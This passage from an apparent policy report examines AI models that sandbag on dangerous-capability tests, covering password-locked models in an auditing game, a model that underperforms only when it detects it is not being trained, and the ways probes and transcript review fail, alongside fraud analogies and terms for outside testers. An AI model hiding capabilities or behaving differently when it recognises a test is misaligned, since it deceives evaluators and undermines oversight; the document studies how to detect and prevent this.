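In the Astra case, staff noticed a problem and had months to study it, but a client's testers might have a few weeks and no particular suspicion. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues, from the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, published measurements of how well testers would do under such conditions.

The study was a game between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless they received a password. The other three were honest, but the red team gave two of them odd behaviours, such as switching languages, to make detection harder. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. It did not know how the red team had made the models, and its only other model for comparison was a weak one that it knew to be honest.

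The blue team first had 160 person-hours to question the models, read transcripts and examine internal activity, but it could not train the models. It then had another 80 person-hours when it could also train them. The table lists the probability of sandbagging that the team assigned to each model. An answer counted as correct if the team gave at least 90% to a sandbagger or at most 50% to an honest model.

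| Model | Truth | After 160 hours, no training | After 80 more hours, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Honest | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Yew | Honest | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was sandbagging on most of the tests. The team was also highly suspicious of Yew, the weak comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. It had expected a larger model to do better, so it mistook Yew's lack of ability for sandbagging.

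A client that fined the developer of every model the blue team rated at 90% or more would have fined four developers after the first phase, three of them innocent, and three after the second, two of them innocent. The real error rate might be lower, because Taylor and colleagues suspect the blue team exaggerated its confidence to meet the rules for winning. Five models are also too few to estimate a rate.

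Reading transcripts produced many false alarms. An automated assistant declared Baobab suspicious partly because its accuracy, 49.9%, was so close to 50% that it looked deliberate. Changing the prompts was no more reliable. Some honest models improved when given instructions unrelated to the task, and the blue team never found a principled way to distinguish innocent improvements from suspicious ones.

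The most informative method in the first phase was a probe, a simple program that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Its readings were high for Cedar across many tests. But some honest models also produced high readings, and the blue team did not trust the probe enough to act on it. The rules required evidence that a referee could follow. A court or an arbitrator would require the same, and a high probe reading is hard to explain to either.

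The red team designed its models to deceive, so the game's results apply better to a dishonest contractor than to an honest one whose model sandbags on its own. Such a model might be easier to catch because it reveals its reasoning in its chain of thought, or harder to catch because it adapts to the testers' methods. In an earlier trial with simpler models, the blue team made no false accusations but failed to identify one sandbagger with confidence.

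### Training a model to stop holding back

The blue team's most effective method was to train a model repeatedly on one correct worked answer from a test, then run the test again. This restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The team ran out of time before it could try the method on the test that Oak was failing, so the result for Oak comes from an analysis after the game. That test was a set of capture-the-flag tasks, the closest of the five tests to the cyberattack test in the running example.

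Other kinds of training worked less well. Training a model not to refuse had no effect on the sandbaggers. Training on a test other than the one in question helped expose Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but would not have exposed a model like Oak. A client worried about cyberattacks would therefore need correct worked answers to cyberattack tasks.

The blue team got its worked answers from a more capable model. A client may not be able to do this, because a contractor's new model could be the most capable in existence, and even human experts may struggle to check its work. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* reports a study of this situation by Ryd and colleagues. They trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to give plausible wrong answers on request in up to 90% of cases. They then tried to recover its real ability using two much weaker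 models, GPT-4o-mini and the even weaker Llama 3.1-8B, and ten answers known to be correct. The tasks were olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming.

Researchers compared supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it gets a reward when a weaker model approves its answer.

| Method | Share of full performance recovered |
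|---|---|
| Supervised training on GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85–94% |
| Supervised training on Llama 3.1-8B's answers, mathematics | 40% |
| Supervised training on the ten correct answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Almost no gain in nearly all runs |
| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 88–99% |
| The same two steps with Llama 3.1-8B, when the model could tell training from real use | 36% in mathematics, 60% in science |

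Reinforcement learning alone failed because the model either learned to satisfy its weaker supervisor with convincing wrong answers or never gave a correct one. Supervised training first stopped the model from habitually answering wrongly, so reinforcement learning then had correct answers to reward. The combination worked even with Llama 3.1-8B.

Near a threshold, training that recovers 88% of a model's performance may not be enough. If the model in the example can reach 56, recovering 88% of that would give an average score of about 49, and the contractor would still have a 57% chance of earning the fee. At 99% recovery, the average would be about 55 and the chance about 9%.

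The last row of the table is more worrying because a model that could distinguish training from real use answered correctly during training and went back to wrong answers afterwards. Ryd and colleagues deliberately gave their model this ability. The figures for Opus 4.6 and Astra suggest that leading models can already make similar distinctions at least sometimes, although recognising a test is not quite the same as recognising training.

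Both studies used models that researchers had trained to underperform. This habit may be shallower than one a model develops by itself, and Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore for this reason. Ryd and colleagues also used short, single-step tasks, whereas a long attack on a network would give a model many more chances to fail without drawing attention.

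### Removing sandbagging and proving it

Testers can find out what a model is able to do by training it on a test, but this is a much less reliable way to tell whether the model was holding back before, because the training can also improve an honest model.

In the auditing game, one worked answer raised honest Baobab's score on a set of difficult science questions by 10 percentage points, the minimum difference the red team's password had to make for a model to count as a sandbagger. The honest comparison model also gained 10 points on one group of tasks. Most models rose to nearly 100% on noughts and crosses because the opponent always played the same way, so the worked answer showed them a sequence of moves that would always win.

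Even when a model is sandbagging, the size of the improvement doesn't reliably measure how much ability it concealed. Training raised Oak's score on the capture-the-flag tasks by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so most of the gain from training came from something other than lifting the sandbagging. A client that treated all 35 points as hidden ability would have accused the developer of concealing almost three times as much as it had.

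Suppose the model in the example averages 44, then 54 after training on a worked answer. If the fee depends on the score after training, the contractor does not earn it, and nobody has to decide why the score rose. This is fair if the attacker the client worries about could do the same training, because latent capability then includes whatever that training can bring out. If the attacker could only use the model through a public website, 54 would overstate the danger, and the contractor could fairly object.

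To penalise a contractor for sandbagging, the client would also have to show that the model could already have scored the extra 10 points before the training. If the penalty is for misconduct, the client would have to show too that the contractor knew the model was holding back or had arranged for it to do so. A password that restores the model's performance would be excellent evidence, because it teaches the model nothing, but a dishonest contractor probably wouldn't hand it over. Training records might reveal a deliberate scheme, but they would be less useful for explaining accidental underperformance, as OpenAI's unfinished search for the cause of Astra's behaviour suggests.

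A tester could show underperformance without training the model by writing two versions of the same technical problem, one that looks harmful and one that looks harmless. If the model did consistently worse on the harmful-looking version, the client would know that it could do better than its score implied. OpenAI's experiment with Astra shows that this can work. But a model like Cedar, which underperformed on most tests, might do equally badly on both versions. Even a clear gap would not show whether the developer knew about it, since Astra's gap surprised OpenAI's own researchers.

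Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train models on the test's own tasks to remove any sandbagging, whether or not anyone has detected it. They leave reliable detection to further research. A contract could follow that advice by requiring the training in every case, not only when a contractor is under suspicion.

A contract that instead penalised only contractors that knew about sandbagging would give them a reason not to look for it. A laboratory would earn the same fee for the same low score whether or not it ran Anthropic's comparison of successive versions, but if it ran the comparison and found two unexplained declines, it would have a record that a client could later use against it.

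## What happened where people were paid on measurements they controlled

The closest real counterpart to the threshold fee is a safety bonus that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a utility owned by the US government, paid a construction contractor for keeping its injury count low. The contractor counted the injuries itself.

### Safety bonuses at three nuclear sites

TVA had hired Stone & Webster Construction, a subsidiary of the Shaw Group, to maintain and modify its Browns Ferry, Sequoyah and Watts Bar nuclear plants. According to *Contractor falsified safety, health records in order to collect bonuses* (2012), an article in the trade magazine ISHN, the contract paid bonuses for meeting several performance goals. One goal was worker safety, measured by the injury rate and the total number of injuries at each site. This measure did not require an official to judge the quality of the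 work, as the award fees of US defence contractors do.

The contractor's safety manager, Walter Cardin, decided how to record each injury. US rules require employers to record certain work-related injuries, such as those that need more than first aid or keep the worker off the job. When injuries put a bonus at risk, Cardin classified them as too minor to record, as causing no lost time, or as unrelated to work.

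*Former Shaw Group Safety Manager At TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2013) reports that prosecutors presented evidence of more than 80 injuries from 2004 to 2006, including broken bones, torn ligaments and hernias. The company used false injury rates to collect more than $2.5 million in bonuses. Some workers testified that the fraud had delayed their medical treatment or kept them from being treated properly.

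The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, cited the company in 2007 and referred the case to the Department of Justice. TVA's inspector general investigated for six years, reviewing over 500,000 documents and interviewing hundreds of witnesses. At his trial in 2012, Cardin denied knowing that the bonuses depended on his classifications, but investigators had found emails he had sent about it and related papers in his desk. The jury convicted him on eight counts of major fraud. In April 2013, a judge sentenced him to six and a half years in prison, which included extra time because he had lied in court.

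The company settled for $6.2 million and had to accept two years of monitoring by the inspector general. World Nuclear News' *Jail sentence for falsification* dates the settlement to early 2009. In ENR's *Shaw Group To Pay $6 Million For Unit's Improper Records*, a spokeswoman said the company admitted no wrongdoing and had cooperated once it realised the records were wrong.

A settlement of this size is a weak deterrent. If a company gains $2.5 million by misreporting and pays $6.2 million if caught, misreporting is profitable whenever the chance of getting caught is below about 40%, leaving aside legal costs, the monitoring and damage to the company's reputation. At the same ratio, the penalty for the $20 million threshold fee would be about $50 million. If the chance of getting caught were one in ten, that would be less than a third of the loss needed to deter weak testing.

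The bonuses were also small compared with the contract. ISHN puts the contract at more than $1 billion over ten years and ENR at $10 billion, so the bonuses were about 0.25% of even the lower figure. A client therefore cannot assume that a small fee is harmless just because the contractor has much more money at stake elsewhere.

Outright fraud also took fewer willing participants than one might expect. *Man sentenced in TVA fraud case*, in the Chattanooga Times Free Press, reports that court documents referred to co-conspirators, but the jury heard that the contractor had between 1,500 and 2,000 employees at just one location. Many of them must have known about individual injuries, though not necessarily how Cardin had recorded them or that the record affected a bonus.

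### Injury counts in other workplaces

One conviction shows that such fraud can happen but not how common it is. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has looked at the wider problem twice and found mixed evidence.

GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009) surveyed health practitioners who treated injured workers. Company officials or workers had asked more than a third of them to give inadequate treatment so that an injury would stay off the record. Company officials had pressed 53% of the practitioners to play down injuries, and workers had pressed 47%.

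One practitioner described a manager who took an injured worker to several providers until one certified that the injury needed only first aid. Each provider may have given an honest opinion, but the manager chose which one counted. Running a capability test five times and reporting only the lowest score would be similar. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, found that it can also matter who pays the person doing the measuring.

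The survey also suggests a link with bonuses. Among practitioners who had felt pressure from workers, 61% knew of a safety incentive scheme at a site where they treated people, compared with 41% of those who had felt none. The schemes may not have caused the pressure, since large or dangerous workplaces might have more of both. More than three quarters of the practitioners thought that workers sometimes avoided reporting injuries because of such schemes, but 72% said the schemes motivated people to work safely.

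GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) looked for research on how safety incentive schemes affect injury reporting. It distinguished rate-based schemes, which reward a low number of reported injuries, from behaviour-based schemes, which reward actions such as pointing out a hazard. Of 26 studies of workplace safety, six evaluated incentive schemes, and only two of those examined whether people reported injuries. Neither found an effect on reporting.

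These two studies are weaker evidence against the worry than they first appear. Only one covered rate-based schemes. It surveyed nurses in two states about how often people at their workplaces reported injuries, so it measured the nurses' impressions rather than actual reporting. The other covered only behaviour-based schemes, which give nobody a direct reason to hide an injury.

Three more of the studies found that incentive schemes reduced injury rates, though in one only behaviour-based schemes did. But a scheme that discourages reporting also lowers the recorded injury rate, so a fall in that rate cannot show whether a workplace became safer. Similarly, if capability scores fell after a client introduced the threshold fee, the client could not tell from the scores alone whether the models were less capable or the contractor had under-elicited them.

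Several of the more than 50 experts and officials whom GAO interviewed thought rate-based schemes could discourage reporting, especially when the injury was easy to hide and the reward was large. Group rewards add pressure from colleagues, because one person's report can lose everyone the prize. Some experts said the effect was hard to measure without access to medical records. There is therefore little direct evidence that such schemes commonly cause under-reporting.

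A client can also create the incentive without paying a bonus. Some companies ask manufacturers for their injury rates before awarding a contract. GAO estimated that 38% of manufacturers that received such requests had rate-based schemes, compared with 13% of contract manufacturers that received none. The samples were small, so the margins of error were wide, and large firms may be more likely both to receive requests and to run schemes. But safety experts also told GAO that contractors feel pressure to lower their rates to avoid losing bids. An AI laboratory that expected governments to prefer models with low danger scores could feel similar pressure even if its contract had no threshold fee.

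A low injury count can mislead even if every entry is correct. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. The refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low injury and illness rates. An independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting potentially risky conditions, and that BP had mistaken improving personal injury rates for a sign that its industrial processes were safe. Nobody has shown that the bonuses caused the explosion. But the refinery's injury record mostly reflected common accidents and was a poor measure of the risk of a rare disaster, which mattered most. A client could make the same mistake by rewarding low scores on short cyber tasks when it is mainly worried about a long attack on a power grid.

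### Audits that relied on the employer's records

Each year, OSHA audited employers' injury logs at about 250 of some 130,000 worksites in high-hazard industries. An analysis of three years of audits found the logs more than 90% accurate, which is the best evidence that most employers record injuries honestly.

However, the auditors mainly compared the logs with medical files, accident reports and other records that the employer also supplied. Interviews with workers were the only source that did not come from the employer, but GAO found that inspectors held them in only about half of the audits and often reached fewer people than the procedure recommended. The audits also took place about two years after the injuries, when many workers had left or could no longer remember the details.

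GAO recommended that OSHA require these interviews and that inspectors interview another worker when the one selected was unavailable. OSHA agreed, and a temporary enforcement programme required interviews, but it had no rule about substitutes and expired in 2012. GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

An auditor who checked a capability score only against the contractor's own logs would make the same mistake, because the logs could not show what a stronger test would have found.

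Honest errors further complicate such audits. In GAO's 2009 survey, 41% of practitioners said company officials' misunderstanding of the recording rules affected the accuracy of the records. An employer accused of hiding an injury can plausibly say it misread the rules, much as a laboratory can say it thought a low token cap was normal.

US policy on rate-based schemes has changed several times. In *Employer Safety Incentive and Disincentive Policies and Practices*, Fairfax (2012) told OSHA's regional staff that a scheme could break the law if the reward was large enough to deter a reasonable worker from reporting an injury. He warned that the risk might be greater when managers' bonuses also depended on low reported rates. He recommended rewarding people for identifying hazards or taking part in accident investigations instead. OSHA also barred companies with rate-based schemes from the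 programmes that exempt exemplary employers from routine inspections.

By 2016, OSHA's position was that employers could not pay bonuses based on injury rates. OSHA Law Blog's *OSHA Clarifies Agency's Position on Drug Testing and Safety Incentive Policies* (2018) explains that the agency reversed this position in October 2018 and allowed such bonuses under certain conditions. OSHA had changed its view of how much risk to accept in return for the possible benefits, although it had not found a way to prevent manipulation of the injury count.

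### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen changed its product instead of falsifying records as the TVA contractor did. It needed US approval to sell its diesel cars, which required them to emit less than a set amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, in a laboratory test. A low reading therefore earned Volkswagen the revenue from selling the cars, just as a low reading earns the threshold fee. Carmakers run most of these tests themselves and submit the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which repeats some in its own laboratory.

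Any honest technician who repeated the official laboratory test would have got the same low reading as Volkswagen. According to the EPA's notice of violation of September 2015, software in the cars detected the test by tracking the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It turned the emissions controls fully on during the test and made them less effective on the road.

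Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them around California. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had hired them to find out how clean diesel cars in the United States were in real use. The two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, although both had met it in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the instruments or the roads were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' results.

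When the researchers published their results in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It recalled the cars for a software update, but the California regulator tested them again and still found high emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception only in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, on top of a settlement of up to $14.7 billion, mostly to buy back cars and compensate their owners.

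Volkswagen's software could recognise a test, as a sandbagging AI model might. The researchers exposed it by measuring emissions in ordinary driving, but a client worried about a dangerous AI capability would find that method harder to copy. Diesel cars emit nitrogen oxides whenever they are driven, whereas hardly anyone uses an AI model for cyberattacks in ordinary work, so the client could monitor a model for months without seeing that ability.

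Password-locking would be even harder to detect than Volkswagen's cheating. Volkswagen's cars ran clean only during laboratory tests, so testers could expose them by measuring emissions on the road. Without the password, a password-locked model would appear just as weak under realistic conditions as it did in the test.

The researchers could also get the cars without asking Volkswagen. A government that commissions a model for its own use may never release it, so outside researchers couldn't discover a discrepancy by accident.

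### AI developers that declare a risk without proof

No AI laboratory has been publicly proven to have weakened a dangerous-capability test for gain. Developers have exploited measurement rules when they wanted high scores, as with the private model variants on Chatbot Arena. For dangerous-capability tests, some of the public evidence points against similar manipulation.

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for a user. As a precaution, the company treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its safety framework, which required extra safeguards. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, it took the same approach with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and its first release treated as High in cybersecurity.

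Anthropic had made a similar decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards before establishing whether the model required them. In all these cases, a developer that cared only about avoiding the cost of safeguards could have pointed to the inconclusive evidence and carried on as before. The declarations are therefore evidence against the most cynical view of laboratories. Concern about its reputation, its legal liability or the harm itself could lead a company to report a danger that it could have left uncertain.

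These declarations are weaker evidence about what the same companies would do under a threshold fee. After the declarations, OpenAI had to pay for safeguards but could still sell both products. Customers can also take a high rating as a sign that a model is unusually capable. And declaring a risk as a precaution can take less work than ruling it out, because the developer avoids spending weeks trying to elicit an ability it may never find.

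Suppose a laboratory expects safeguards to cost $3 million and values the benefits of a precautionary declaration, such as lower liability and a better reputation, at $5 million. Without a fee, it makes the declaration because it comes out $2 million ahead. If a client offers $20 million for staying below the threshold, making the declaration would mean giving up that fee for a net benefit of $2 million. The same laboratory now has a strong reason to treat inconclusive evidence as a low result. These figures are invented, but they show why good behaviour without a fee does not predict behaviour with one.

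The absence of a proven case is also hard to interpret. Laboratories declare risks publicly, but one that tests weakly and reports a low score looks the same from outside as one with a safe model. Nobody can tell from the announcements how many models should have received a high rating but did not. Some leading developers seem to have been willing to act on incomplete evidence of danger when it cost them relatively little, but nobody has observed what they would do with 20 million dollars at stake.

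### Who could testify about an untested ability

The TVA fraud involved more than 80 injuries, which workers could describe and which appeared in medical records that Cardin did not control. Volkswagen's cars emitted gas that could be measured on public roads. If nobody has elicited a capability from a model, there is no equivalent evidence of it until somebody uses it, and by then the client may be investigating an attack. The client might not even be able to tell which model the attacker used.

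Prosecutors could also show that Cardin's statements were false, because he recorded work injuries as unrelated to work and the injured workers contradicted him. A contractor that sets a low token cap and reports a score of 44 has not lied if the model did score 44. To bring a comparable case, the client would need evidence of something closer to falsification, such as missing runs, a misreported token cap or a password that the contractor had denied using. Internal emails might show that a manager cut the testing budget to protect the fee, as Cardin's emails showed that he knew about the bonuses, but the manager would not need to write the reason down.

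The AI client has one advantage over TVA. If it keeps an exact copy of a model, it can test that model again years later, while nobody can rerun a working day at Browns Ferry in 2005. OSHA's auditors arrived after workers had left and memories had faded, but stored weights do not change. If a later test gets a higher score with tools that were available at the time of the first one, the contractor cannot blame the difference on better technology. The client would have to keep the old tools as well as the model, and pay somebody to look for an ability that the first test did not find.

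## Having someone else draw out the model's capabilities

The client could pay someone to look for untested abilities before it pays the fee, instead of years later. In independent elicitation, the people who draw out the model's capabilities didn't build it and don't gain from a low score. The contractor can still earn the 20 million dollars, but it no longer sets the token cap, picks the scaffold or decides when to stop trying.

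In the two-action model, having someone else draw out the model's capabilities reduces m, the amount by which a unit of hiding lowers the score. In the 20-million-dollar example, this makes restraint the contractor's most profitable choice, because the contractor can no longer earn the fee by testing weakly.

In practice, m will not fall to zero, because a contractor that no longer controls the test can still password-lock the model, hand over a weak snapshot or withhold information from the testers. How far these tactics succeed depends on the terms under which the testers work.

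### What the testers need

OpenAI let ARC, the organisation that METR later grew out of, test GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before releasing it in 2023. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes ARC's view that a reliable judgement would need further experiments, on the final version of the model and with ARC doing its own fine-tuning. A client that ties a contractor's fee to a capability threshold should insist that the outside evaluator can test the final model and do its own fine-tuning.

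The testers should also choose the tasks. A contractor that picks them can leave out the attacks its model is best at. But the choice of tasks affects what the threshold means, because a model that scores 50 on one set might score 35 on a harder one. The testers could assemble a large pool of tasks before the contract starts, try them on existing models, and draw from the pool at random when the new model arrives.

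The testers need both the version of the model that the client will receive and one without the safeguards that can lower its score. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a commercial product's request limits may also leave outsiders with too few runs for a statistically meaningful result. Permission to train the model matters because training restored the sandbagging models' performance in the auditing game.

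Testers who depend on the contractor for computing power are in a weak position, since the contractor can ration it. AI companies have given METR computing credits for its research, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. The client could avoid this dependence by buying the testers' computing time itself.

Outside evaluators have also had little time, with about a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, build a scaffold for the model or repeat failed tests. Even skilled and honest testers can therefore under-elicit when their schedule is tight.

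Finally, the testers need to be able to report what they find. Some details of a weapons test have to stay secret, but the client should get the full results without the contractor editing them first. The testers should also have the right to publish at least their conclusions. Otherwise, an official at the client who has championed the project, and may prefer to hear that the model is safe, could bury the report.

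### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, AL1 to AL3, which combine access to the model, time, and information about the model. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What testers can do | What they can find | What they may miss | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question the model, its earlier snapshots and a version without safeguards; read its chain of thought; switch off classifiers | Obvious dangerous abilities, and whether a refusal explains a failure | Abilities that their prompts do not bring out | Somebody misuses the version without safeguards |
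| AL2 | Train the model on their own data; see the probabilities behind its choice of words; change how it selects them | Abilities that appear after training, and a more reliable upper estimate of capability | Behaviour that shows up only in the model's internal activity | Outsiders work out the model's design, or leak ways around its safeguards |
| AL3 | Examine and change internal activity; train the model towards any objective they choose | Signs of concealment that never appear in the model's answers | Anything their methods do not yet detect | Outsiders reconstruct some or, in the extreme case, all of the weights |

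The testers also learn more about the developer's own work at each higher level. At AL1, the developer might only state whether its internal results agree with theirs. OpenAI once gave METR such an assurance. At AL2 it describes its methods in detail, and at AL3 it hands over full reports and transcripts. With 20 million dollars at stake, a bare assurance from the contractor is weak evidence. Full reports would show the testers the highest score the contractor's staff had obtained, which they could then try to match. But a contractor that expects to hand over its records has a reason not to run a strong test.

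AL1 gives testers little protection against a dishonest contractor. Testers can ask a password-locked model thousands of questions without finding the password, and Charnock and colleagues report that methods that use only questions and answers have proved unreliable at finding such triggers. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models much more capable than their predecessors, and AL3 when a deployment decision depends on the result. A threshold fee also makes a large payment depend on the result, so the client should want at least AL2, and AL3 if it suspects deliberate hiding of capabilities.

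These levels come from published research and discussions with experts. Charnock and colleagues did not run the same test at each level, so they don't estimate how many points a client would gain from each step up. They considered AL2 clearly within the companies' reach in January 2026, but no outside evaluator had yet tried AL3's deepest access on a closed model.

A developer can reduce the security risks by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting testers work through a controlled interface, or by having them work on site. It can also record everything they do, bind them to secrecy and give them accounts that expire. These precautions take staff time. They matter less if the contract transfers the weights to the client, because the testers can then work on the client's computers and the contractor has already accepted that someone else will hold the model. The contractor could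 still reasonably object to testers who also work for its rivals.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Hiring an outside tester is not enough if the company under test chooses and pays the tester. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where heavily polluting factories have had to submit a yearly report from an independent auditor since 1996. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment conducted there with the state's pollution regulator.

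Under the old system, auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report, but a plant could still choose an auditor known for leniency. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably never took the measurements.

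The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system and left the others under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money |
| Fee per plant | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000, 40,000 or 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
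| Repeat measurements | No regular ones | A random 20% of readings, without warning |

Engineering colleges that did not otherwise audit these plants took the repeat measurements, or back-checks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Near the end of the second year, they also measured a sample of plants under the old system, without telling those plants' auditors in advance.

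Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for fine particles from boiler chimneys, while the back-checks found 59%. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. The auditors seem to have invented readings low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention. A client that sees repeated scores just under 50 should also be suspicious.

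Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference, which fell to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The result is still encouraging for the threshold fee, because some plants reduced their pollution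 once they could no longer count on a favourable report. The equivalent for a contractor is removing a dangerous ability instead of hiding it.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus probably helped, because auditors reported much more pollution when it began, but other changes at that time could have had the same effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. With back-checks alone, for example, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient so they would be rehired. A client that copied only the central payment and let the contractor choose the tester might get much less than the 80%.

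Random assignment would also be harder with AI models. The Gujarat experiment included between 34 and 42 audit firms, but far fewer organisations can test an advanced model for dangerous abilities, and some specialise in biology or deception.

More fundamentally, two competent technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but two AI testers who both use a low token cap will also agree, and both will be wrong. If the client paid testers for matching a back-check, it would reward them for guessing how little effort the second team would make. It should instead compare their score with the highest one anyone gets within the limits agreed for the attacker.

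### What to pay the testers for

One obvious scheme is to pay testers the bonus mentioned earlier if they get the model to score above 50. But a contractor that expects a thorough test may remove the ability in advance, and the tester then earns nothing for being thorough.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this problem in regulatory markets, where the government requires AI companies to hire private regulators and sets the regulators' targets. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed a similar system in which the state would approve private bodies to certify AI models. In the paper's model, each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection methods, and companies see this decision before choosing whether to develop their systems safely.

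The government can pay the regulator a bounty for each unsafe company it catches, or "vigilant" pay, which the regulator receives by default and loses if it misses an unsafe company. In Bova and colleagues' main example, the government pays 1.2 units. Good methods cost the regulator 1 unit and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, while poor methods cost nothing and never catch one. The table gives the regulator's profit.

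| How companies behave | Bounty, good methods | Bounty, poor methods | Vigilant pay, good methods | Vigilant pay, poor methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most. Under the bounty, a good regulator deters the companies from behaving unsafely, so it catches nobody and loses its investment. Regulators learn not to invest, and the companies become unsafe again. Under vigilant pay, the good regulator keeps its 1.2 units because nothing unsafe got past it, and makes a profit of 0.2. The poor regulator loses its payment. When poor methods detect nothing, vigilant pay works in this case as long as it exceeds the extra cost of good methods.

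The first row shows why vigilant pay does not keep every regulator using good methods. If companies are safe whatever the regulator does, the regulator earns more by saving the cost of those methods. It may become complacent, and the companies may then start to take risks again. Bova and colleagues find this cycle in their simulations.

Like the companies in the last row, the contractor in the running example can respond to a strong tester by removing the ability. This is a reason to pay the testers a fixed fee and have them lose part of it if somebody later gets a much higher score from the stored model using tools that were available when they tested it.

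But the model assumes that the government always finds out when a regulator has missed something, and a real client sometimes would not. Suppose careful testing costs the testers an extra 1 million dollars, there is a 50% chance that the AI model is dangerous, and only careful testing would reveal it. If the client back-checks 20% of low scores, as in Gujarat, and the back-check never fails, careless testers have a 10% chance of being caught. To deter carelessness, they would have to lose more than 10 million dollars when caught, which a small non-profit probably could not cover. If the client back-checked every low score, 2 million would be enough. The client could also pay directly for the computing time and staff hours that the testers actually use, so that they save nothing by stopping early.

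Where testers' income comes from matters, as well as how their fees are calculated. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and that the two have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Non-profit evaluators in talks with Anthropic, by contrast, would use their own funding. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that anyone embedded in a lab should have no other significant commercial business with it.

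A non-profit that takes no money from a laboratory may still depend on it for access to the newest models. Without them it cannot do its work or easily attract donors, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the laboratory. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, much as the plants in Gujarat chose their auditors. A government client has more power than these evaluators. It can pay the testers itself and require the contractor to admit whomever it sends, so no tester needs the contractor's goodwill to be hired again.

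The contractor might fairly object that such testers would favour the client, which saves 20 million dollars if the score reaches 50. Testers who wanted a high score could train the model on attacks until it learned something new, or give it help that no attacker would have. The contract should therefore name the bounding user and set limits on training, tools and computing budget before anyone sees the model. The testers' pay should not depend on whether the client owes the fee.

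### Outside testing in late 2026

The EU's AI Code of Practice requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, and treats at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that it does not specify what appropriate access means in practice. A client that simply copied the word into its contract would therefore be inviting a dispute over its meaning. Charnock and colleagues think their three levels of access correspond to three standards in the code: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. They acknowledge that others may read the code differently.

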